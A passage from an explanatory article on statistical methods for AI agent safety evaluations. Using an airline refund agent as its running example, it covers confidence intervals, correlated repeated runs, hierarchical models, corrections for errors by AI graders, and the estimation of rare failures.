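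The exact method is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of every possible count of failures, instead of approximating it with a bell curve. The upper end is the failure rate *p_U* at which *k* or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p_U*^*i* (1 − *p_U*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.025, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* runs fail. The lower end is the rate at which *k* or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, or zero if *k* is zero. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof for an upper limit of this kind. The upper limit can fall below the true rate only when the failure count is so low that the chance of a count that low or lower was under 2.5%. Such counts occur at most 2.5% of the time. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the interval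 misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is and however few runs there are.

This guarantee makes the interval wider than it usually needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation than the simple one. Arawjo also recommends Wilson for pass-fail results on 15 to 100 items, and warns against the bootstrap, which imitates repeated studies by resampling the observed results. If none of the observed runs failed, none of the resampled ones will either. Across all 360 cases in *PresenceBench*, there were 13 failures. The exact interval is 1.9% to 6.1% and the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 6.1%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

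The choice of interval can matter for rarer failures. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 0.017%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single failure puts the whole interval above it. That error at least makes the model look worse than it is. The exact interval is easier to defend for a release decision because the case for it doesn't depend on how it performs on average.

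### When no run fails

Suppose all *n* runs pass. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this limit to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is at the upper end. The two-sided exact interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper end is about 3.7/*n*.

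| Clean independent runs | 95% upper limit | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. It could also be far lower, or zero, because the test only rules out rates much higher than 0.3%.

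The rarer a failure is, the less a test with no failures helps to estimate its rate. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A clean result on all 520 helps to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, because it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. It does little to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%, where it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

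The bound also applies only to the requests the evaluator sampled. Ten clean runs of a single refund request give no information about other requests, and the upper bound on that request's own failure probability is still 26%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as a possible probability of unsafe output for a single prompt. At that rate, ten runs of the prompt would almost never produce an unsafe output.

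### Why repeated runs are not independent

The airline might instead collect 200 requests and run each one ten times, which also gives 2,000 runs. If 4% of these runs fail, the estimate is the same as before but much less certain.

Two runs of one request share the same wording, booking record and policy text, so an agent that misreads an ambiguous fare rule once will probably misread it again. The software samples new tokens each time, but both runs have the same scenario failure probability, which may be far from the average. The tenth run of a request therefore adds much less information about the airline's other requests than the first.

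The *within-scenario correlation*, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. The correlation is 0 if every scenario has the same failure probability, and 1 if each scenario either always fails or never does. At a failure rate of 4% and a correlation of 0.5, a scenario that has failed on one run will fail on the next 52% of the time.

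With *m* runs of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For the airline, this factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3, so the margin widens from about 0.9 percentage points to 2.0. The interval is 2.0% to 6.0% instead of 3.1% to 4.9%, and the 2,000 runs give the same precision as about 364 independent ones.

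The zero-failure bound changes too. If all 2,000 runs had passed, the safe upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Even if 1.5% of the airline's requests always failed, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them were among the 200 tested. Claiming a smaller limit requires an assumption about the correlation between runs of the same request.

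Scenarios can be related to each other as well. If an AI model writes fifty refund requests from one template, a weakness in handling that template affects all fifty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with both cases by *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. Let *s_i* be the result of run *i* and s̄ the average over all *n* runs. Then

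SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s_i* − s̄)(*s_j* − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same cluster. If runs in a cluster tend to pass or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. When every scenario has the same number of runs, a simpler method gives nearly the same answer: average the runs of each scenario, then treat the 200 averages as the data.

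Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. When the clustered error is three times the naive one, the questions provide about as much information as one-ninth that number of independent questions.

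Clustered standard errors need many clusters to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they produced intervals that were too narrow when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data came from the same model that the Bayesian method assumed, which gave that method an advantage it would not have on real data.

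### More runs or more scenarios

Miller splits the variance of an estimated rate into two parts. With *n* scenarios and *K* runs of each,

variance of the estimate = (*V_between* + *V_within* / *K*) / *n*

*V_between* is the variance of the scenario failure probabilities, and *V_within* is the average variance between runs of one scenario. More runs per scenario reduce only the contribution of *V_within* to the variance of the estimated failure rate, while more scenarios reduce both contributions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and also notes that rerunning the same questions cannot reduce data noise.

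In the airline's example, with a rate of 4% and a correlation of 0.5, both variances are 0.0192. The same 2,000 runs then give very different margins of error.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.0 |

If only the overall rate matters and new scenarios take no effort to create, one run of each is best. But scenarios often take a lot of work. An expert may need a day to build a realistic task for an agent, while running it again takes little effort by comparison. Miller's rule is to add runs until *V_within* / *K* is much smaller than *V_between*. With 200 scenarios, the airline's margin is 2.7 points with one run of each, 2.1 with four, 2.0 with ten and 1.9 with a million.

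Miller also works through a case in which scenario probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per scenario, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, because this changes the behaviour under test. A request that fails 5% of the time at the normal temperature, which the airline's customers use, may never fail at zero. The change may not even make the estimate more precise. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every probability into 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature.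 The estimate is therefore no more precise than before, and the evaluator can no longer reduce the variance by repeating runs.

### A fixed test set and similar unseen scenarios

The margin of 2.0 points applies to the failure rate across all the requests from which the 200 were drawn. If the airline only wants to know how often the agent fails on these 200 requests, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty, so *V_between* drops out and the margin is 0.6 points.

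*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formalizes this distinction. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The point estimates are usually similar, but the intervals are not. The naive margin of 0.9 points for the airline's repeated runs is too wide for the fixed set and too narrow for unseen requests.

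NIST's publication summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, the model that did better on the benchmark might do worse on another set of questions.

A fixed set suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version handles the same cases as the last one. Running both versions on the same scenarios also cancels much of the variation between scenarios. A release decision needs the wider interval because it concerns requests that customers will make in the future. Even that interval covers only new scenarios from the same population. Requests that a manager picked by hand are not a sample from a defined population, and no formula can correct for that.

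### What an average hides

Running each scenario once cannot distinguish an agent that fails every scenario 2% of the time from one that always fails the same 2% of scenarios, but running each of 200 scenarios ten times is enough to tell them apart.

| Expected result | Every scenario fails 2% of the time | 2% of scenarios always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 2,000 runs | 40 | 40 |
| Scenarios with at least one failure | 37 | 4 |
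| Within-scenario correlation | 0 | 1 |
| 95% margin for unseen scenarios | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Customer who tries again after a failure | Succeeds 98% of the time | Never succeeds |

Real agents are often closer to the right-hand column. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) gave four models 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, usually ten times each. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. An average can hide such a difference. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one that involved judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, and their success rates varied more between questions.

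*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026, extending a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues) compares two OpenAI models on 80 prompts and finds differences that the overall result hides. An AI judge preferred each model about half the time overall, but repeated runs showed that one model had over a 75% chance of winning on 23 prompts, and the other did on about 20.

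The simplest way to report the spread is to count how many scenarios failed in none of their ten runs, in one, in two, and so on. An evaluator can also report how many scenarios probably have a failure rate above a threshold such as 10%, along with the within-scenario correlation. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* explains, this correlation rises when the tasks vary more in difficulty, so it is not a fair way to compare agents tested on different tasks.

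Identifying the worst scenarios takes more runs than estimating the average failure rate. If every scenario really fails 2% of the time, about three of the 200 will still fail at least twice in ten runs, an observed rate of at least 20%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for how well repeated runs separate real differences between agent set-ups on one task from noise. The average of *n* runs has a reliability of *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs and a reliability of 1 would mean no noise. Applied to scenarios with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a reliability of 0.5 for one run and 0.91 for ten. With a correlation of 0.05, ten runs reach only 0.34.

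An average can also hide how bad the failures are. For example, the 80 failures in the airline's first test, which used 2,000 separate requests, could include several kinds of mistake, some worse than others.

| Severity | Example | Failures | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Asks for a document it already has | 70 | 3.5% | 2.7% to 4.4% |
| Serious | Denies a valid refund | 10 | 0.5% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
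| Severe | Pays the refund to a stranger | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.18% |

Most of the failures in the 4% total are minor mistakes. If a wrongful denial costs the airline $200 and a payment to a stranger costs $5,000, the ten denials cost an average of $1 per request. No payments to strangers occurred in the test, but at the upper end of the interval for their rate, they would cost about $9 per request. A single combined score would hide the airline's uncertainty about this failure, which is the one it knows least about and could cost it the most.

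### Hierarchical models

An evaluator with ten runs per scenario could estimate each scenario's failure rate separately, which gives very noisy estimates, or pool all the runs, which ignores differences between scenarios. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. It assumes that each scenario has its own failure probability, drawn from a common distribution. Estimating the distribution and the individual probabilities together moves each scenario's estimate towards the average, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

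One simple version describes the scenario probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the average failure rate is μ and a scenario has failed *k* times in *m* runs, its estimated failure probability is

(*k* + *s*μ) / (*m* + *s*), where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

Suppose a request failed in two of ten runs, and the average failure rate across requests is 4%. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, failure rates differ greatly between requests, and the estimate for this request is 19%, close to the raw 20%. If the correlation is 0.05, most of the gap between 20% and 4% is probably luck, and the estimate is 9.5%.

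In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Such a model typically assigns an ability to each AI system and a difficulty to each question, and the difference between the two determines the probability of a correct answer. They tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. When the statistical model fit the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averaging, with narrower uncertainty intervals.

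It also estimates the difficulty of each question, which can expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, usually including one that question difficulties follow a bell curve on a transformed scale. Evaluators can partly check this assumption, but if failures are rare, the results contain little information about the few worst scenarios, so the estimates for those scenarios depend largely on the assumed curve.

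**HiBayES**, the UK AI Security Institute's framework from Luettgau and colleagues, adds more levels. Runs belong to tasks, tasks to subjects, and subjects to broader domains, and the estimates at each level use data from the others. The framework is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The output is a *credible interval*, which contains the true rate with a stated probability if the prior and the model are right. HiBayES helps most when an evaluation has fewer than 20 results, where the usual formulas are unreliable. Such small tests are common because one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

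Ordinary binomial models fitted the GAIA results badly because so many tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. A model with a beta distribution for each task's success rate fitted better. The software lets evaluators compare several models, but they have to choose the candidates and check that the calculation has worked, which takes more skill than computing a standard error.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, while HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains. These figures measure different things, although Luettgau and colleagues present the plain average as an overestimate. HiBayES gave the domains equal weight, which is right only if the evaluator cares about them equally. HiBayES also treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely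 inside the other's. A model tested only a handful of times has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so an evaluator using this rule can mistake a lack of data for evidence of equality.

**Bayesian evaluation of each prompt.** Kher and colleagues use a simpler model that does not pool data across prompts. Each prompt has its own beta(α, β) prior, which becomes beta(α + *r*, β + *n* − *r*) after *r* occurrences of the behaviour in *n* runs. A computer draws a rate for every prompt from these updated distributions, calculates a summary such as the average, the number of prompts above a threshold or the worst prompt's rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in that summary.

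The worst prompt is often the most important for safety. On 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the method gave a 90% probability that there was at least one request that GPT-4o mini refused less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request would almost always succeed on the first attempt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini failed 4 of 15 tasks in a single run at temperature zero. In repeated runs at temperature one, it completed two of those four tasks at least ten times in fifteen.

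The method can also choose to run next the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty. This took 43–44% fewer runs on the two agent benchmarks to count the prompts above a reliability threshold. On JailbreakBench, it reduced the number of runs by 54–84% at thresholds of 80% or lower, but not at all at 95%, because the model refused nearly all the prompts at similar rates. The Bayesian calculation stays valid when earlier results decide which prompt to run next, whereas ordinary confidence intervals usually assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance.

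The method treats the prompts as a fixed and independent set, so its intervals do not cover unseen scenarios. Giving each prompt its own prior can also badly distort the average failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the airline gives each of its 200 requests a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and all ten runs of every request pass. The estimated failure rate is then 1/12, or 8.3%, for each request and for the average, which has a 95% interval from about 7% to 9%. Yet 2,000 clean runs on 200 random requests support an upper limit of 1.5%. The airline has in effect assumed separately for each request that its agent fails half the time, and ten clean runs per request are too few to overcome that assumption. A hierarchical model avoids most of this error because it uses the results from all 200 requests together to estimate how common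 failures are.

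## Correcting for mistakes by the grader

The calculations so far assume that the grader marks every run correctly. In large evaluations the grader is usually another AI model, because people are too slow. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment covered about 1.3 million conversations. At one minute each, one person would need almost eleven years of full-time work to grade them. Pinterest uses an AI grader to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this grader is about 15 times faster and over 10 times cheaper than human review, with decisions of similar quality.

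AI graders also make mistakes, some of them systematic. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that graders tend to give higher marks to models from their own family and can prefer longer answers or a particular style.

Two numbers describe a pass-fail grader. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable runs that it flags. Together they determine how many runs it flags overall:

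flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

If no run failed, the grader would still flag runs at the false positive rate (FPR). Each real failure raises that run's chance of being flagged from the FPR to the true positive rate (TPR).

### Solving for the true failure rate

Rearranging the relation gives the true rate:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders.

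Suppose the airline's agent pays a refund to the wrong person in 30 of every 100,000 runs. The grader catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good runs.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 30 | 27 |
| Acceptable runs | 99,970 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 127 |

The grader judges 99.9% of the runs correctly, yet it reports a failure rate of 127 per 100,000, more than four times the true rate. Only about a fifth of the runs it flags actually failed.

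If the airline knows both error rates exactly, the formula corrects 127 to 30. But a small error in its estimate of the false positive rate makes the corrected number badly wrong.

| False positive rate the airline assumes | Corrected failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 52 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 30 |
| 0.12% | 8 |
| 0.13% | −3 |

A mistake about the true positive rate changes the estimate much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 34 per 100,000. To know the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the airline would need people to label about 96,000 acceptable runs, which is nearly all the labelling that the AI grader was supposed to replace.

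Dobi and colleagues had the same problem at Pinterest. They write their grader's instructions to keep false positives low, as long as it still catches enough violations. As a rule of thumb, they start applying the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the airline's case, the false positive rate is almost four-fifths of the flagged rate. They also distrust sudden rises in the measured rate of a rare violation, because grading errors push it upwards. When an alert goes off, the grader marks the same items again, and experts check the flags that contribute most to the estimate before anyone accepts the rise as real.

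### Certifying a rate below a limit

Deciding whether to release a model requires knowing whether its true failure rate is below some limit *L*, and uncertainty in the grader's error rates has to count against the model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above *L* until the data make that implausible, so whoever wants to release the model has the burden of proof.

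1. People label a small random sample of runs, and the AI grader marks the same runs. Comparing the two gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
2. The AI grader alone marks a much larger sample.
3. The evaluator converts the limit into the flagged rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce: *L*′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *L*.
4. The evaluator lowers *L*′ by a safety margin and certifies the model only if the flagged rate in the large sample is below the result.

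For a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model, the margin is

1.645 × √( *L*′(1 − *L*′)/*n_G* + *L*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n_F* + (1 − *L*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*n_A* )

Here *n_G* is the number of runs that only the AI grader marked, and *n_F* and *n_A* are the numbers of failures and acceptable runs that people found in the small sample. The first term under the root accounts for ordinary sampling error, and the other two account for the uncertainty in the estimates of the grader's error rates.

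Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels. Suppose people find 20 failures among the 100, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Then *L*′ is 30%. If the margin covered only sampling error in the AI gradings, the model would pass if the grader flagged less than 29.2% of runs. The full margin lowers this threshold to 25.0%, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 18.7%. Almost all of the margin comes from the small human sample, so a million more AI gradings would raise the threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points.

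The team also tried the test on three public datasets. Jigsaw contains online comments and Hate Speech Offensive contains tweets. The models being tested had to classify these as toxic or not, and each misclassification counted as a failure. SafeRLHF has human safety labels for responses by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The test wrongly certified models about as rarely as intended, and with reliable graders it certified good models more often than a test using only the human labels. All the models were small and old, and they failed far more often than 30 times in 100,000. One classifier was wrong on 41% of the tweets.

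The theorem by Feng and colleagues allows the chance of wrong certification to exceed 5%, although they describe that limit as a guarantee. The excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, including the number of human-labelled failures. In their own examples, four samples of 25 tweets gave estimates of 53%, 16%, 8% and 0% for one grader's false positive rate. With the 53% estimate, the test certified the classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, although the limit was 30%. On the same data, the formula for the true rate would have given −17%, an impossible value that would have alerted anyone who calculated it.

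Adding the AI grader is not always an improvement on the human labels. If both samples are large and *p* is the true failure rate, it helps only when

(TPR − FPR)² × *p*(1 − *p*) > *L*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*p* + (1 − *L*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *p*)

With the 90% and 10% grader and a limit of 25%, the condition is met for a model that fails 20% of the time but not for one that fails 10% of the time. It is also not met for the wrong-person refunds. If the limit is 50 per 100,000 and the true rate is 30 per 100,000, the right side is more than four times the left, even though the grader wrongly flags only one good run in a thousand. To meet the condition, the grader's false positive rate would have to be below about 17 per 100,000, which is lower than the agent's failure rate. Using only human labels is hardly practical either, since the airline would need roughly 66,000 of them for an 80% chance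 of certifying this agent.

When human labels are few, ruling out implausible error rates for the grader can improve the estimate of the failure rate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, TPR and FPR together, but keep the TPR and FPR within ranges that the human labels suggest. This adds some bias but reduces random error. It cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped the runs by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest where human labels were scarcest.

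### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* measures how much higher the grader's flagged rate is than the human failure rate on the labelled runs, and subtracts that difference from the flagged rate in the large sample. This correction doesn't use the grader's error rates. Suppose people find failures in 4% of 500 labelled runs, while the grader flags 7% of the same runs, which is 3 points too high. If the grader flags 6% of a further 10,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 3%.

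A tuned version decides how much weight to give the grader:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large sample − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the AI grader. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 4% + 0.5 × (6% − 7%) = 3.5%. The software sets λ to the value that should give the smallest error, so a poor grader gets little weight. The Rogan–Gladen formula instead divides by TPR − FPR, which is small for a poor grader, so it magnifies every error.

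Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the basic method is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen formula, and that for pass-fail grades no standard method beats the tuned one. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. With human labels for only 10% of the votes, the tuned method's 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless, at 76 to 96 points wide. Without correction, the intervals for some pairs of models never contained the true win rate.

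Prediction-powered inference also usually beat the certification test in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. They defend their test by saying that it shows TPR and FPR, which help a developer choose a grader. But a developer can calculate both from the same human labels and still use prediction-powered inference for the estimate.

Even the best method would do little to narrow the interval for wrong-person refunds. By the formulas of Chen and colleagues, the ideal λ is about 0.21, and unlimited AI grades would make the interval only about 10% narrower than it would be with human labels alone. These methods assume that people label a random sample of runs, and almost none of the runs in that sample are failures.

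The airline would do better to sample flagged and unflagged runs separately. In 100,000 runs, people would check all 127 flags and find the 27 real failures, which would remove the false positives. They would then label a random sample of the unflagged runs to look for missed failures. If they labelled 5,000 and found none, the upper limit on missed failures would still be about 60 per 100,000, twice the true failure rate, so these would now cause most of the uncertainty.

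### Disagreement between graders

Evaluators often choose a grader and its instructions once and never test the alternatives. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures how much a result depends on such choices. The framework, *total evaluation error*, splits the variation in scores among the scenarios, the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the grader and repeated runs. In simplified form, with *N* scenarios and *M* graders,

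variance of the average = *V_scenarios*/*N* + *V_graders*/*M* + *V_interaction*/(*NM*)

*V_graders* measures how much graders differ in overall strictness, and *V_interaction* measures how much they disagree about particular cases. Adding scenarios does not reduce the *V_graders* term, because a grader that is too strict stays too strict however many scenarios it grades.

Messing had three AI graders score 141 responses that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. In this analysis and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the correct ones. Using three graders and three prompt wordings roughly halved the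 standard error but cost nine times as much.

More data can make an interval less reliable. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, the target was the average over three AI graders and five prompt wordings. The 95% intervals from one grader and one wording were reasonable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around that one grader's opinion. The simulation shows how much one configuration differs from the others, but not which of them is right. An evaluator who has measured a grader's error rates against human labels needs Messing's wider interval less, because the correction already removes the effect of that grader's strictness.

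An evaluation can use several graders without increasing the number of gradings. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates graders so that each run has one grader and every grader marks the same number of runs. Their differences in strictness then cancel in the average. In 51% of trials on the benchmark MT-Bench, a single grader disagreed with a five-grader panel about which of five models was best. Rotation cut this to 20% with the same number of gradings.

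A grader may also be stricter with some models than with others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that this limits how well a single grader can tell models apart, however many prompts it marks. When one grader scored MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, reliability could not exceed 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no noise, even with only current models as graders. Asking which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986, but whichever answer came first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

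*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits a statistical model to human and AI grades together to find out why graders disagree. It presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for comparing graders, which runs in HiBayES, the same software as the institute's hierarchical models. In the statistical model, each score depends on the grader, the AI model that wrote the answer, the question and the answer's length. A term for each pairing of grader and AI model shows whether a grader favours models from its own family. A single analysis estimates how the tested models compare and how the graders differ, with uncertainty for both.

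In one example from Dubois and colleagues, human and AI graders seemed to disagree badly. Agreement rose substantially when they removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement was a constant difference in strictness. All their examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can find the kinds of bias built into the data, but not how large those biases are in real graders.

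If the grader's false positives were random, the airline could grade every run three times and take the majority, which would cut a false positive rate of 0.1% to about 0.0003%. But this wouldn't correct a constant error, such as always flagging a certain kind of harmless refund.

### Errors that no correction repairs

All of these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. Suppose another 20 runs in every 100,000 pay out on forged documents that look genuine to both the AI grader and the airline's staff. Both label those runs as acceptable, so even a perfect correction to match the staff's labels gives a rate of 30 per 100,000 when the true rate is 50. More labels from the same staff would narrow the interval around 30 without correcting this error.

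Adding more AI graders does not help if they all miss the same thing. Zhu and colleagues point out that any bias the whole panel shares becomes part of the panel's average, and rotation cannot remove it. Graders from different developers are better than several from one. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so a panel from one family is less independent than its size suggests. The airline could also plant forged documents and count how many the grader catches. That measures the true positive rate only for the forgeries somebody thought to make, and a new kind of fraud could still get past everyone.

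The labelled runs must also resemble the runs being corrected. Prediction-powered inference needs labelled runs from the same population as the unlabelled ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more flexible, because it needs only the grader's two error rates, which can come from different collections of runs. This helps when failures are rare. If 30 runs in 100,000 fail, a random sample of 1,000 has a 74% chance of containing no failures, so the airline might measure the true positive rate on a file of old failures instead. But this works only if the grader catches new failures as often as old ones.

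*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a grader's error rates differ between the models being compared. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, marked the answers right or wrong. A grader's bias can cancel when it treats both models alike, but here the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen formula, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The correction made the error much larger and appeared to confirm the wrong ranking. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated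 its lead at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before reusing any labels, and making weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between models. Error rates can also vary within one model's runs, and a grader may do worse on the risky content that matters most, so Dobi and colleagues draw their validation labels from the same weighted sample as the measurement. An airline that measured its grader's errors on edge cases invented by a manager would probably get the wrong false positive rate for ordinary requests. With 30 failures per 100,000, an error of 0.02 percentage points in that rate is enough to hide most of them.

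## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Even a perfect grader can't count failures that never happen during a test. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once per million responses would happen about 2,500 times a day. Deployment simulation can't measure failures that rare either.

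Rare failures can be concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. If the airline's agent pays the wrong person once in every 100,000 requests, the cause may be one unusual kind of request that always fails, or a tiny chance of failure on every request. The evaluator needs a different method for each case.

| | Few scenarios are dangerous | A given scenario seldom fails |
|---|---|---|
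| What a small test misses | The dangerous scenarios | The failing responses |
| Effect of more runs of the same scenarios | None | Finds failures, but slowly |
| Suitable method | Extreme-value forecasting | Importance sampling and its relatives |

Early work on language models dealt with rare scenarios. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often randomly drawn prompts would lead a model to produce one particular token. The model always took its top-scoring token, so a given prompt either always produced the target or never did. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues call this setting limited in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), and most failures that matter involve a whole response. Later methods cover whole responses and account for randomness in the model's output.

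### Forecasting the riskiest scenarios

An evaluator can learn about untested scenarios from near misses. A model may handle two refund requests a hundred times each without failing, even though its probability of failure is one in a thousand on one request and one in a billion on the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a scenario's failure probability its *elicitation probability*, and uses the differences in a small sample of scenarios to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one.

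1. Measure the failure probability *p* of each scenario in a sample of *m*.
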